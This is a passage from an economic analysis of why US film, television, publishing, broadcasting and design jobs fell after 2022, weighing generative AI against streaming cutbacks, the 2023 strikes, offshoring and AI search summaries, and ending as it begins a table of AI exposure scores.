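This is a good objection to blaming the internet alone. But AI wasn't the only new development, since the strikes and the end of the streaming boom also came after the middle of 2022. Film and TV production lost 37,000 jobs between October 2022 and April 2023, before the strikes and within five months of ChatGPT's release. Studios could hardly have reorganized their work around AI so quickly.

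The contrast between film and live entertainment is better evidence against explanations that would apply to all entertainment. If households had stopped paying for leisure, or if slow hiring across the economy were enough to explain Hollywood's losses, live entertainment should have shrunk in 2023 and 2024 too, but it grew quickly in both years. That leaves causes specific to recorded and published work, including AI, offshoring, competition from social media and the end of the streaming boom. The comparison can't separate these causes, because all of them would hurt film more than live entertainment.

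## Why did film and television lose so many jobs?

Film and television lost jobs mainly because studios and streaming services made fewer films and programmes after 2022. The decline began before ChatGPT came out, and two strikes in 2023 deepened it. Los Angeles did worse than the rest of the country because filming was also moving elsewhere. AI may have caused some of the job losses after early 2024, but neither the timing of the losses nor the productivity figures suggest that it was the main cause.

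### The decline month by month

Most of the jobs lost in film and sound recording were in film and TV production, for which the Bureau of Labor Statistics has monthly payroll figures.

| Month | Production jobs | Change since the row above | What was happening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2020 | 244,800 | | Last month before the pandemic |
| October 2022 | 289,100 | +44,300 | Peak, a month before ChatGPT |
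| January 2023 | 233,400 | −55,700 | Six weeks after ChatGPT |
| April 2023 | 251,800 | +18,400 | Last month before the writers' strike |
| October 2023 | 204,100 | −47,700 | Actors still on strike |
| February 2024 | 232,800 | +28,700 | High point after the strikes |
| November 2024 | 196,800 | −36,000 | Last month before OpenAI released Sora |
| February 2026 | 185,200 | −11,600 | Preliminary figure |

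Nearly a fifth of the jobs had been lost by January 2023, much too soon for AI to be the cause. Part of the January drop may be a measurement problem, since 35,700 jobs disappeared in a single month and about half as many came back by April. April is therefore a safer month to compare with the peak, and more than a third of the eventual loss had happened by then.

Of the 103,900 jobs lost between the peak and February 2026, 47,600 were lost after February 2024, when AI tools could more plausibly have contributed. Most of those were gone by November 2024, the month before OpenAI released its video generator, Sora, to the public. Other companies' video tools were available earlier, and studios could already use AI for scripts and storyboards, so AI could have affected jobs before Sora's release. But production lost only 11,600 jobs in the fifteen months after November 2024, while video generators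 improved enormously.

Even the loss since November 2024 is uncertain. The January 2026 figure was 200,200 jobs, 15,000 higher than February's. Using the average for the three months to February, 190,700, would reduce the loss to about 6,000.

AI's share of the losses could exceed the 47,600 jobs (46% of the total) lost after February 2024, because employment might have kept recovering after the strikes if AI had not existed. But to reach even 46%, AI would have to be responsible for every one of those losses, and the other causes continued after that month.

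### How much of the loss was a boom unwinding?

Production had 36% fewer jobs in February 2026 than at the peak, but only 21% fewer than in February 2016 and 24% fewer than in February 2020. The drop from the peak is larger because studios hired heavily after the pandemic. Of the 103,900 lost jobs, 44,300 had been added since February 2020. Losing the other 59,600 left the industry well below its normal size in the 2010s, which the end of a hiring boom can't explain by itself.

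The boom also looks smaller in hours than in jobs. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, people in the film and video industries worked 784 million hours in 2022, the peak year for jobs, down from 840 million in 2019. These figures include cinemas, which had far fewer staff in 2022 than in 2019, but cinemas probably don't explain the whole drop. Apart from 2020, hours in 2025 were the lowest since 1995.

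### The end of the streaming boom

In the late 2010s and early 2020s, streaming platforms competed for subscribers by paying for a huge number of new shows. Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026), a study of California's creative economy, describes how subscription income didn't cover the cost and the platforms then cut production budgets substantially. The pressure began before ChatGPT was released. In April 2022, Netflix reported its first loss of subscribers in more than a decade.

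*LA Film Industry Faces Crisis* (Hall, 2026) reports national counts of streaming series from an analysis for Los Angeles County. The table shows these counts alongside the average number of production jobs in the same years.

| Year | Streaming series | Production jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 260 | 243,700 |
| 2022 | 539 | 280,100 |
| 2025 | 414 | 193,300 |

Employment fell by 86,800 between the two annual averages, more than either of two simple estimates of the cutbacks' effect. During the boom, the industry added 279 series and 36,400 jobs, or about 130 jobs per series. At that rate, losing 125 series would eliminate about 16,000 jobs. If all production employment had instead fallen by 23%, in proportion to the number of streaming series, the loss would have been about 65,000.

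The lower estimate is probably too low. Many of the new streaming series replaced shows that broadcast and cable channels would once have made, so not all of their jobs were new to the industry. Counting series also leaves out the effect of shorter seasons and smaller budgets. The higher estimate assumes that feature films, commercials and everything else shrank as fast as streaming did, which is hard to know.

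However, platforms made 59% more series in 2025 than in 2019, while production employment was 21% lower. So the end of the streaming boom can't fully explain the job losses unless the newer series employ far fewer people or conventional television shrank a lot. AI could be one reason for smaller crews, but so could tighter budgets and filming abroad.

### The strikes

Hollywood's writers were on strike from May to September 2023 and its actors from July to November. Production lost 47,700 payroll jobs between April and October. Some of those jobs still existed, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't count strikers in its payroll figures, but crews who were not on strike also lost work when filming stopped.

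By February 2024, the industry had regained 28,700 jobs, or 60% of what it lost during the strikes. That left employment 19,000 below its April 2023 level. The shortfall could be lasting damage from cancelled projects, but employment was already falling before the strikes, so the strikes may not have caused all of it.

The strikes less convincingly explain the 36,000 jobs lost later in 2024, because a backlog of delayed projects should have created extra work once people returned. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says the strikes "contributed to" a downward trend that lasted into 2026, a weaker claim than saying they caused it.

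Generative AI was a core issue in both strikes, according to Duke University, and the unions negotiated limits on using written material to train it. Some of the jobs lost in 2023 were therefore connected to AI, even if no studio had replaced anyone with it. But the unions were also fighting over older problems. Researchers at Otis College saw the strikes as reflecting changes that had been reshaping the industry for a decade.

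### Mergers

Mergers usually remove duplicate jobs in departments such as accounting and marketing. Hall gives estimates of the jobs at potential risk from the largest recent deal, Paramount Skydance's acquisition of Warner Bros. Discovery: about 2,495 in Greater Los Angeles and about 6,000 worldwide. Even if all 6,000 were American production jobs and all disappeared, they would equal less than 6% of the losses since October 2022. Most are in areas such as corporate work, technology and real estate, not on film crews.

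A merged studio may commission fewer films and series than the two competing studios did, which could eliminate many more jobs than combining their accounting departments. This effect would be hard to distinguish from the streaming cutbacks, though, because a company with heavy losses and debts has reasons to make fewer shows whether or not it merges.

### Did the work move to other states?

Los Angeles has lost work much faster than the country as a whole. On-location shoot days there fell 46%, from 36,792 in 2022 to 19,694 in 2025. A shoot day is one crew filming for all or part of a day. The 2025 total was 16% lower than in 2024, according to *Rising California Film & TV Tax Credit Productions Signal Growing Industry Momentum*, an update from FilmLA, which handles local film permits.

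The decline continued more slowly in 2026. SHOOT's *Encouraging Signs For L.A. Area Filming* (2026) reports 5,121 shoot days in the first quarter, MyNewsLA's *Film, Television Projects Falter but Tax Credits Bring in New Work* (2026) reports 4,711 in the second, and Fuster's *Los Angeles On-Location Filming Drops Again by 4.8% in Q3* (2026) reports 4,171 in the third. The total of 14,003 is about 7% lower than in the same nine months of 2025.

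Much of the city's loss came from a shrinking market share. Los Angeles made 52% fewer cinema films in 2025 than in 2019, and the county's analysts attribute more than three-quarters of that drop to films going elsewhere, according to Hall. The county's share of streaming series also fell, from 34.6% to 23.6%. But the total number of series grew so much that the county still made slightly more in 2025, about 98 compared with 90.

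Los Angeles County's *Advancing the Resilience of the Film and Television Industry In Los Angeles* (2025) describes a gradual loss of market share over decades. The loss sped up sharply in 2023, when the county's share of American film and TV jobs fell from 35% to 27%, according to the local news site LAist. The strikes probably exaggerated the drop because so many of the writers and actors lived in the county. One of the economists behind that estimate told LAist that the lost share had not gone to Atlanta or any other single rival.

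Moves between states help explain why Los Angeles did so badly, but not why the country lost 100,000 production jobs, since they don't change the national total. According to FRED, film and sound recording jobs in California fell from 172,300 in 2022 to 123,300 in 2025, or 28%. In New York City, the other traditional centre, they fell from 55,400 to 44,200, or 20%. Subtracting both places from the national total leaves a loss of roughly 35,000 jobs, or 16%, in the rest of the country. California's competitors therefore lost jobs too, though a smaller share of them.

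About four-fifths of California's job losses came in 2023, and the state regained none of those jobs in 2024, when its studios could film all year. One would expect this if the strikes hid a fall in how much work companies were commissioning.

### Did it move abroad?

Film companies have good reasons to shoot abroad, including lower wages and generous tax credits. In November 2026, Los Angeles County's supervisors backed a proposal for federal tax credits to bring production to the United States, according to MyNewsLA's *LACo Supervisors Backs Federal Film Tax Credit* (2026).

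California's own subsidies suggest that money affects where productions film. After the state expanded its tax credit, subsidized productions made up 40% of on-location scripted filming in Los Angeles in the third quarter of 2026, twice their share a year earlier. Fuster reports that film and television shoot days held roughly steady as a result, with TV comedies rising from 79 days to 193. Reality TV did much worse. In *Los Angeles On-Location Production Sinks 12% Despite New Tax Credits* (2026), Fuster attributes the second-quarter decline to reality TV's continuing move out of the city.

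British crews are short of work too, which suggests that offshoring was not the main cause of American losses, since Britain is one of the most important countries competing for American productions. Considine (2026), in *ScreenSkills, 4Skills report*, describes a study by the research firm Ampere Analysis of about 250,000 people who work behind the scenes in British film and television. They were working at 50% to 55% of their capacity, compared with 80% to 90% in 2022. British output fell by 13% between 2022 and 2025, mainly because broadcasters and platforms ordered fewer new series and renewed fewer old ones.

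Large-scale British films were an exception. The number of roles on them rose by 15% between 2023 and 2025, so some American work may well have moved to Britain. But the American strikes also halted Hollywood films shooting in Britain in 2023, so that year's figure was a low starting point.

British crews' use of their capacity fell by more than a third, while output fell by only 13%. The most likely explanation is that many people joined the industry during the boom and now share less work. Each production may instead employ fewer people, which would be consistent with either smaller budgets or AI. It is hard to tell which explanation is right without a comparable count of the 2022 workforce.

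A fuller test would include job figures from Canada, where American companies have filmed for decades, to see whether crews there gained the work that British crews didn't. Fuster describes an international fall in production spending, so a Canadian boom large enough to explain Hollywood's losses is unlikely, but there could still have been gains in Canada or in smaller countries such as Hungary. American crews have probably lost jobs to offshoring, particularly on expensive films. The British evidence makes it hard to believe that offshoring was the main cause of the losses, because a simple transfer of work would not leave crews idle in both countries.

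### The shift to online video

Film and television have lost viewers to online video, though Politano gives no viewing figures. This shift began before the job losses and has been gradual, so it doesn't explain why employment suddenly began to fall at the end of 2022, but it could explain why the work didn't come back.

The industry's earnings had not fallen through 2024, although a large loss of audience should eventually reduce them. Film and sound recording produced $116.2 billion of value added in 2022 and $117.2 billion in 2024, in constant 2017 prices, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Gross Domestic Product*. Value added is what an industry produces minus the goods and services it buys from others. Revenue then fell 4%, from $36.2 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $34.6 billion a year later, according to the Census Bureau's *Total Revenue for 512*.

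Audience loss may therefore have mattered more in 2025 than in the years when most of the jobs disappeared. But it could have reduced employment earlier without showing up in total revenue, which includes income from old films and series. Studios may also cut production because they expect audiences to shrink.

Film crews also do some of the work on online video. Hall quotes Adam Fowler, whose firm helped produce the county analysis, as saying that low-budget and digital formats use the same crews, stages and suppliers as film and television. Los Angeles has 67 of the 114 creator, podcast and digital media companies in that analysis. The official data may count jobs at such companies under another industry, and the payroll figures leave out the many self-employed video makers.

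### Did fewer people make the same amount?

If AI were replacing crews, the industry should be able to make as much as before with fewer people, raising output per worker. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' productivity figures for film and sound recording appear at first to show this.

| Year | Output | Labour input | Output per hour | Total factor productivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | +14.0% | +33.7% | −14.9% | +5.1% |
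| 2022 | +12.5% | +6.5% | +5.9% | +10.2% |
| 2023 | +3.7% | −14.8% | +21.0% | +3.7% |
| 2024 | −1.4% | −6.5% | +6.7% | +1.6% |

The combined change from 2022 to 2024 is:

output: 1.037 × 0.986 ≈ 1.02

output per hour: 1.210 × 1.067 ≈ 1.29

The industry's output was 2% higher in 2024 than in 2022, and each hour of work produced 29% more. A reader who saw only those figures might reasonably conclude that a labour-saving technology had arrived.

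But the Bureau usually calculates an industry's output from its sales, adjusted for price changes, rather than from the number of films and programmes it makes (*Productivity and Costs by Industry*, 2026). Sales of old series therefore count as output even when a studio has stopped filming. Los Angeles had 36% fewer shoot days in 2024 than in 2022, a much larger drop than one would expect if smaller crews were making the same number of programmes. Most of the gain in output per hour also came in 2023, the year of the strikes.

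Total factor productivity is a better measure here because it compares output with everything the industry uses, including labour, equipment and services from other companies. Its growth slowed from 10.2% in 2022 to 1.6% in 2024. If AI were allowing studios to make the same films with far fewer resources, that growth should have sped up.

Offshoring also helps explain what happened in 2023. Labour input fell by 14.8% that year, but the industry's combined inputs didn't change. Capital grew by only 1.6%, so purchases of materials and services from other businesses must have risen to make up the difference. If a studio hires a production company in London, the payment counts as a purchased service and the crew's hours don't count as American labour. Offshoring and outsourcing can therefore raise output per hour without making anyone more efficient. Payments for AI tools also count as purchases,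 but in 2023 they were probably far too small to offset such a large fall in labour.

The published 6.7% increase in output per hour for 2024 may be too low. It is roughly consistent with an older release from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, in which hours fell by 7.4% that year. In the Bureau's latest data, they fell by 10.5%. If output still fell by 1.4%, output per hour rose by about 10%. The Bureau has also revised many of its output figures, so the true increase could be higher or lower than that.

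The Bureau's August 2026 release on productivity in 2025 does not cover film, but revenue and hours give a rough idea. Hours fell by about 4% in 2025, and revenue fell by about 4% between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025. Revenue per hour was therefore roughly flat, and slightly lower after adjusting for inflation. This calculation is crude because a single quarter can be unusual. Still, replacement by AI should have become easier to see in 2025, and there is no sign of the jump in productivity it would bring.

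A comparison within the industry also suggests that AI was not the main cause. AI tools are better suited to post-production, such as removing a wire from a shot, than to building a set or driving a truck. If AI had been the main cause, the work that requires crews on location would probably not have shrunk the most. But film and TV production lost 31% of its jobs, while the rest of the film and sound recording industry, excluding cinemas, lost a little over a fifth, going from about 46,000 jobs in August 2022 to 36,000 in October 2025. This is weak evidence because the second group combines post-production companies with distributors and the music business, and post-production companies may have done worse than the others.

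## Why are publishing, broadcasting and design shrinking?

Newspaper, magazine and book publishers have lost jobs since 2022 at almost the same rate as in the 2010s, so Politano is right to treat most of that decline as part of an older trend. AI summaries in search results have reduced news sites' readership, but publishers lost more jobs in 2023, before Google introduced the summaries, than in either 2024 or 2025. The decline in broadcasting looks more like a break with the past, since more than a third of its job losses came in five months of 2026. For graphic design, the public data are too poor to show how many jobs have been lost.

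### The long decline of publishing

American publishers have been cutting jobs since about 2000. The table gives annual Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for newspaper, magazine, book and directory publishers combined, and for newspapers alone.

| Year | All publishers | Newspapers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 | 833,000 | 459,000 |
| 2005 | 714,800 | 395,600 |
| 2010 | 527,900 | 266,600 |
| 2015 | 435,600 | 201,100 |
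| 2019 | 329,600 | 145,000 |
| 2022 | 269,700 | 106,000 |
| 2025 | 229,500 | 82,200 |

A fuller count from unemployment insurance records shows similar losses. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industries with employment decreases from 2000 to 2024* (2025) reports that newspapers lost 79% of their payroll jobs over that period and magazines 61%.

To see whether the recent losses are unusual, one can extend the trend from before the pandemic and compare it with what happened. There are two simple ways to do this. One assumes that publishers lose the same number of jobs every year. They lost 503,400 between 2000 and 2019, or about 26,500 a year, so by 2026 they would have:

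329,600 − 7 × 26,500 ≈ 144,000 jobs

The other assumes that they lose the same percentage every year. Between 2000 and 2019 that was about 4.8%, which gives:

329,600 × 0.9524⁷ ≈ 234,000 jobs

The annual series stops at 2025. If publishers lost as many jobs in 2026 as in 2025, they now have about 218,000. That is 74,000 more than the first method predicts and 16,000 fewer than the second, so the choice of method decides whether publishing looks better or worse than expected. The period used for the trend matters too:

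| Trend period | Method | Expected in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2000–2019 | Same number each year | 171,000 | 144,000 |
| 2010–2019 | Same number each year | 197,000 | 175,000 |
| 2015–2019 | Same number each year | 171,000 | 144,000 |
| 2000–2019 | Same percentage each year | 246,000 | 234,000 |
| 2010–2019 | Same percentage each year | 241,000 | 228,000 |
| 2015–2019 | Same percentage each year | 217,000 | 202,000 |
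| Actual | | 229,500 | about 218,000 |

The percentage method makes more sense. Losing 26,500 jobs a year would leave publishers with no employees by about 2032, and a shrinking industry usually has fewer jobs left to cut each year. By the percentage method, employment is somewhat below the two longer trends and somewhat above the late-2010s trend.

Employment also fell below the longer trends too early for AI to be the cause. If the 2010–2019 trend had continued, publishers would have had about 282,000 jobs in 2022. They had 12,000 fewer, and in 2025 they were 11,000 below the trend. The pandemic created the gap, which did not widen during the next three years of generative AI. Publishing jobs fell by 5.2% a year from 2022 to 2025, compared with 5.1% a year in the 2010s.

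### Newspapers, magazines and books

The total combines industries that have done quite differently. Here are the average annual changes in the Bureau of Labor Statistics series for newspapers and its indexes for magazines and books:

| Publishers | 2000–2019 | 2010–2019 | 2015–2019 | 2022–2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newspapers | −5.9% | −6.5% | −7.9% | −8.1% |
| Magazines | −3.6% | −3.4% | −5.6% | −4.3% |
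| Books | −2.3% | −2.7% | −4.7% | +2.5% |

Newspapers have lost jobs a little faster since 2022 than in the 2010s as a whole. If they had lost jobs at the 2010–2019 rate after 2022, they would have had about 4,000 more in 2025. But their decline was already speeding up before the pandemic, and the rate since 2022 is almost the same as in 2015–2019.

Employment at book publishers, surprisingly, rose by about 8% between 2022 and 2025 after falling for two decades, even though AI can now produce whole novels. The size of the gain is uncertain, because an older Bureau of Labor Statistics release showed 58,200 book publishing jobs in both 2022 and 2024, but the decline seems to have stopped.

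Publishing lost a net 40,200 jobs between 2022 and 2025. Newspapers lost 23,800 and magazines roughly 9,000, while books added about 4,000. The other 12,000 or so, more than a quarter of the net decline, were lost at publishers of directories, mailing lists, greeting cards and the like, which have little to do with journalism or literature. These businesses had lost most of their jobs long before ChatGPT.

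The biggest weakness of this calculation is that the series probably leaves out web-only outlets, which had grown strongly up to 2016. If those outlets explain why Politano's publishing loss is about 20,000 higher, that part of the loss reverses their earlier growth rather than continuing an existing decline. They also depend heavily on search engines, where AI could have hurt them most.

### How AI search can cost publishing jobs

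AI can eliminate journalists' jobs even when it doesn't write articles, by reducing visits to the websites they work for. In May 2024, Google introduced AI Overviews, AI-written summaries at the top of its search results. When a summary answers someone's question, they no longer need to visit the website that supplied the information. The website then shows fewer advertisements and earns less, which can eventually lead it to cut staff.

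The best evidence for the first step is a randomized experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They had 1,065 Americans use a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For one randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI Overviews from Google's results and moved the other links up to fill the space. A control group saw Google as usual. Over 95% of people in the two groups didn't notice a change or weren't sure.

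When Google showed an AI Overview, people in the control group clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search. People whose extension hid the overview clicked 0.61 times, so the summaries reduced clicks by 38%. A June revision of the paper put the figure at 39.8%, according to the trade site PPC Land. The two groups behaved almost identically on searches that didn't trigger an overview, so the difference is hard to attribute to anything else.

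The 38% applies only to searches with an AI Overview, which were about 42% of the total. The effect on all searches is smaller:

lost clicks per search: 0.42 × (0.61 − 0.38) ≈ 0.097

clicks per search without overviews: 0.42 × 0.61 + 0.58 × 0.63 ≈ 0.62

reduction: 0.097 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 16%

The loss of clicks is probably even smaller for news sites. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches through Google in March and April 2026, and only 13.7% produced an overview. The rate was 7.5% for politics and 9.8% for sport, but 39.9% for science and 46.1% for hobbies and leisure. If each overview reduces clicks by as much as in the experiment, news sites would lose about 5% of their clicks from trending searches, and about 3% from political ones. Sites that give practical advice, such as how to prune roses or when to refinance a mortgage, could lose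 much more.

These estimates miss people who have stopped using a search engine for some questions. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* describes a study of 2,041 people who started using chatbots such as ChatGPT in their first year. They searched as much as before for about five months, and then their searches fell by 21.7%, mostly because they asked search engines fewer questions. Their traffic to the web's smallest sites fell by 41.8%, while their traffic to the 500 largest did not fall significantly.

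### How much traffic have news sites lost?

The best-known figures come from Chartbeat, a company that measures website traffic. *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Google search sent 33% fewer visitors to more than 2,500 news sites in November 2025 than a year earlier. The drop was 38% for American sites, according to PPC Land.

That comparison exaggerates the longer-term decline. American search traffic was only 22% lower than in May 2023, so it must have risen before it fell:

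0.78 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 1.26

American news sites got about 26% more visitors from Google in November 2024, the month of the presidential election, than in May 2023. Some of the drop a year later came from readers losing interest after the election. A 22% decline in two and a half years is still serious, and much larger than the 3% to 5% one would expect from AI Overviews on news searches. Chatbots could account for some of the difference, as could changes to Google's ranking system and readers moving to social media.

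Small publishers, with 1,000 to 10,000 daily page views, lost 60% of their search traffic over two years, while large publishers lost 22%, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). A mid-2025 survey of 19 publishing companies also fits the idea that news suffers less than other subjects. Google referrals were down by a median of 7% at news brands and 14% at the others, Digiday reports. Traffic from breaking news may even have grown. One analysis described in MediaPost's *Search Clicks Show Major Decrease As Traffic For Top Stories Grows* found that it doubled for publishers between November 2024 and early 2026, while ordinary search clicks fell by 42% after Google expanded AI Overviews in May 2025.

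Google disputes that publishers are losing much. Liz Reid, its head of search, wrote in August 2025 that total clicks to websites were "relatively stable" and that reports of large declines used "flawed methodologies". The company has also argued that the remaining clicks are worth more. Chartbeat data published by Search Engine Roundtable gave Reid some support at the time, showing that search still supplied 19% of publishers' traffic in July 2025, up from 15.5% in January 2019. But Google's total could hold steady while news sites lose clicks to Reddit or YouTube, and the decline in Chartbeat's data became much clearer later in 2025.

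The claim that AI Overviews lead to better clicks has less support. In the browser experiment, people who clicked after seeing an AI Overview spent about as long on the website as people who hadn't seen one, according to the Indian School of Business's *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*. In June 2026, Britain's competition regulator ordered Google to let publishers keep their articles out of its AI search features, but gave it up to nine months to comply.

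### From lost visits to lost jobs

Some publishers have tied cuts to falling search traffic. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and the company cut 21% of its staff, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026 and blamed the "decimation of search traffic". The music site Stereogum attributed the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue to AI Overviews, according to Xu and colleagues.

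These cases are good evidence that falling search traffic leads to job losses, but weaker evidence that AI is responsible. Business Insider's decline began before ChatGPT was released and two years before AI Overviews existed. Executives also have a reason to blame Google for cuts they might have made anyway.

How much traffic a publisher loses when search traffic falls depends on how much of it comes from Google. If a fifth of visits come from Google, a 38% fall in search traffic removes about 8% of all visits, and a 22% fall removes about 4%. If publishers cut staff in proportion, the industry would lose about as many jobs as it ordinarily does in one or two years. The magazine company Dotdash Meredith got about 60% of its traffic from Google in 2021, so a 38% fall in Google visits would have removed nearly a quarter of its traffic.

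But a fall in visits does not necessarily lead to an equal fall in jobs. PPC Land reports that Chartbeat found direct visits to news sites partly made up for the lost search traffic. Condé Nast, which publishes Vogue and The New Yorker, increased its revenue in 2025 through subscriptions, events and licensing, even though search's share of its visits had fallen from more than half to a quarter.

Publishers lost fewer jobs in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023, so the timing doesn't suggest that AI Overviews have had a large effect on jobs so far. The effect may be delayed, since a publisher can live on its savings or existing advertising contracts for a while. In California, newspaper, magazine and book jobs fell from 20,500 in November 2025 to 19,900 in March 2026, according to FRED. The decline was continuing there, but these figures don't show that it had sped up.

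Publishers may also cut jobs because they expect to lose traffic. In a survey, 280 media leaders from 51 countries expected search traffic to fall by another 43% within three years, according to the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*.

There is little sign that publishers have singled out writers and editors for cuts. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, studied job advertisements from 30 large news sites. Advertisements for editorial jobs fell after 2022, but more slowly than those for other roles. This is evidence against newsrooms replacing writers with AI on a large scale, but it is consistent with audience loss, which would hurt advertising sales staff as much as reporters.

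About three-quarters of the large news sites blocked AI companies' crawlers (programs that collect web pages). In the six weeks after a site did so, its traffic fell by around 7% compared with sites that hadn't yet blocked them, perhaps because chatbots then mentioned the site less often. The estimate is imprecise, and the estimated drop fades after about 20 weeks.

### Broadcasting and streaming

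Broadcasting lost jobs slowly for almost four years and then quickly:

| Period | Jobs lost | Average per month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2022 to March 2025 | about 17,000 | 550 |
| March 2025 to June 2026 | 3,600 | 240 |
| June to November 2026 | 12,900 | 2,600 |

Politano describes the years before the downturn as tranquil. If employment would otherwise have stayed flat, the whole loss of about 33,500 jobs is a departure from trend. But growth at streaming services could have offset losses elsewhere in broadcasting, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information* includes companies that broadcast only over the internet in the broadcasting industries. infoDOCKET reports that the Bureau had already listed radio in 2016 among the industries that the internet had hurt. If streaming was offsetting such losses, the old decline never stopped, and after 2022 streaming no longer made up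 for it.

Cable channels are in a similar position to radio. They earn money from subscriptions as well as advertising, and American households have been cancelling cable for about a decade. Companies across the information sector also hired too many people after the pandemic and have since cut back, according to Axios. Those two causes could explain the slow job losses up to early 2025 without AI.

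The loss of cable viewers is a less convincing explanation for the sudden drop in 2026, because viewers didn't leave ten times faster in July than in June. A few large corporate decisions, such as cuts around a merger, would fit better. But even if all 6,000 jobs at risk in the best-known deal, Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, were in American broadcasting, they would make up less than half of the recent drop. Separately, Congress withdrew $1.1 billion of public stations' federal funding in July 2025.

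Some of the drop may not be real, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics has not yet checked these months against its fuller count. Announced cuts don't help much in judging the monthly figures. Entertainment and media companies announced more than 17,000 job cuts in 2025, 18% more than the year before, according to the trade site Mediabistro. But broadcasting employment barely changed between August and December of that year, staying at about 334,000 in the Bureau's data published at the time.

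Good evidence that broadcasters cut these jobs because of AI is hard to find, perhaps partly because media companies say little about using it. *AI Skill Demand and Employment Stratification in Copyright-Intensive Information Industries* (Palmedo, Lutes and Safner, 2026) is the most relevant study. It covers film, publishing and broadcasting from 2018 to 2024 and compares employment with the number of job advertisements in which employers ask for AI skills.

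Before late 2022, more demand for AI skills generally coincided with stable or growing employment. Afterwards the link weakened for university graduates, men and mid-career workers, the groups for whom it had been positive. Companies may have begun to use AI instead of hiring, or companies in trouble for other reasons may have been advertising for AI skills. The researchers do not claim that AI caused the change, and their data end too early to cover the drop in 2026.

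### Design

Graphic design is the hardest of the three to judge because the official figures usually combine it with other fields. The monthly payroll series for specialized design services grew in the year to October 2026, but it also covers interior and industrial designers. Palmedo and colleagues left design out of their study because their data grouped designers with lawyers and management consultants.

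Politano may have a more detailed series that shows a decline in graphic design jobs. His total could include about 20,000 lost jobs in graphic design and smaller industries combined, but we can't tell from it how many were in design. Even an accurate count of jobs at design firms would miss the many designers who are self-employed or work in other industries.

Job postings are another measure, and the most optimistic figure comes from Adobe, which sells Photoshop and other design software with AI features. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) reports that American postings for creative professionals rose by 8% between September 2025 and April 2026, from about 10,500 to 11,300. Adobe takes this as a sign that AI is redistributing creative work instead of replacing the people who do it.

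The 8% figure is unreliable because Adobe changed its data source between the two dates. The September postings came from the job sites Indeed, Behance and Dribbble, while the April postings came from Revelio Labs, which gathers postings from many sources. Adobe says a policy change at Indeed forced the switch.

The share of postings classed as creative jobs rose from 38% of about 28,000 in the first sample to 45% of about 25,000 in the second. A change that large in seven months more likely came from the new source than from the job market. Employers may also advertise more in April than in September. The figures are compatible with a real rise, no change or a fall.

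Independent research from Harvard Business Review, which Columbia SIPA (2026) cites, is more encouraging for designers. It found that American job postings for analytical and creative roles have grown by 20% since ChatGPT's release, while those for routine administrative roles have fallen by 13%. But the analytical and creative category includes data analysts, so it could grow by 20% even if demand for illustrators and graphic designers collapsed.

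Advertising, where many designers work, looks much worse. The industry and related services such as public relations had 488,600 jobs in May 2025, 54,000 fewer than a year earlier, according to Bureau data that Mediabistro quotes. That drop of nearly 10% is so large that a data revision may account for some of it.

Adobe's own interviews suggest one way AI could be contributing. Several designers said they were getting fewer orders for social media posts because clients had started making them with AI. Demand for major advertising campaigns was holding up, and some clients banned AI from the final version. If that pattern is common, people who mainly produce small, routine items would lose their jobs first, and those losses could easily go unnoticed in a count of all creative job postings.

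## Are the jobs most exposed to AI shrinking fastest?

Creative occupations with high AI exposure scores have not clearly lost more jobs than other creative occupations. Otis College found that the highly exposed occupations grew while California's creative industries shrank, and a national study of artists found no fall in earnings and mixed evidence on employment. Young workers are the main exception, as employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 has fallen in exposed occupations, but the best data on this leave out most freelance and project-based creative work. The two studies of creative workers end in 2024 and 2025, so they don't cover the newest AI tools.

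### How exposure scores work

If AI is replacing people, the occupations whose work it can do should lose jobs first. To test this, researchers need a score for how much of each occupation's work AI could do or help with. Several of the studies below use an index that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. They took lists of each occupation's tasks from O*NET, a US government database, and gave every task a value:

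- 1 if a language model could at least halve the time the task takes, with no loss of quality
- 0.5 if that would require extra software built around the model
- 0 otherwise

An occupation's score is the average over its tasks. Take a hypothetical occupation with ten equally important tasks, five worth 1, four worth 0.5 and one worth 0:

(5 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) ÷ 10 = 0.70

The economist Christos Makridis, in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, gives these scores for the arts:

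| Occupation | Exposure score |
| --- | --- |
| Music directors and composers | about 0.70 |
| Special effects artists and animators | about 0.54 |
| Disc jockeys, art directors, producers and directors | about 0.50 |
| Craft artists and choreographers | 0.27 to 0.28 |
| Actors | about 0.18 |
| Dancers | about 0.04 |

*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) applies the same kind of score to job advertisements and gives poets, lyricists and creative writers the highest average exposure of any occupation, at 0.84.

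A task gets full marks even if a person still has to do half the work, so a score of 0.70 doesn't mean that AI can do 70% of a composer's job. The score also doesn't predict what employers will do with the time saved. A composer who works twice as fast might write more music, or a studio might hire fewer composers.

Exposure can also differ a lot from actual use. *The Art in Artificial Intelligence* (Vu and Laghaei, 2026), a report for the Canadian think tank the Dais, ranks tasks by exposure, by how much harm a mistake would do, and by how often people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude for them. The figures are percentiles, so a task at 75 ranks above three-quarters of all tasks.

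| Task | Exposure | Harm from mistakes | Use of Claude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
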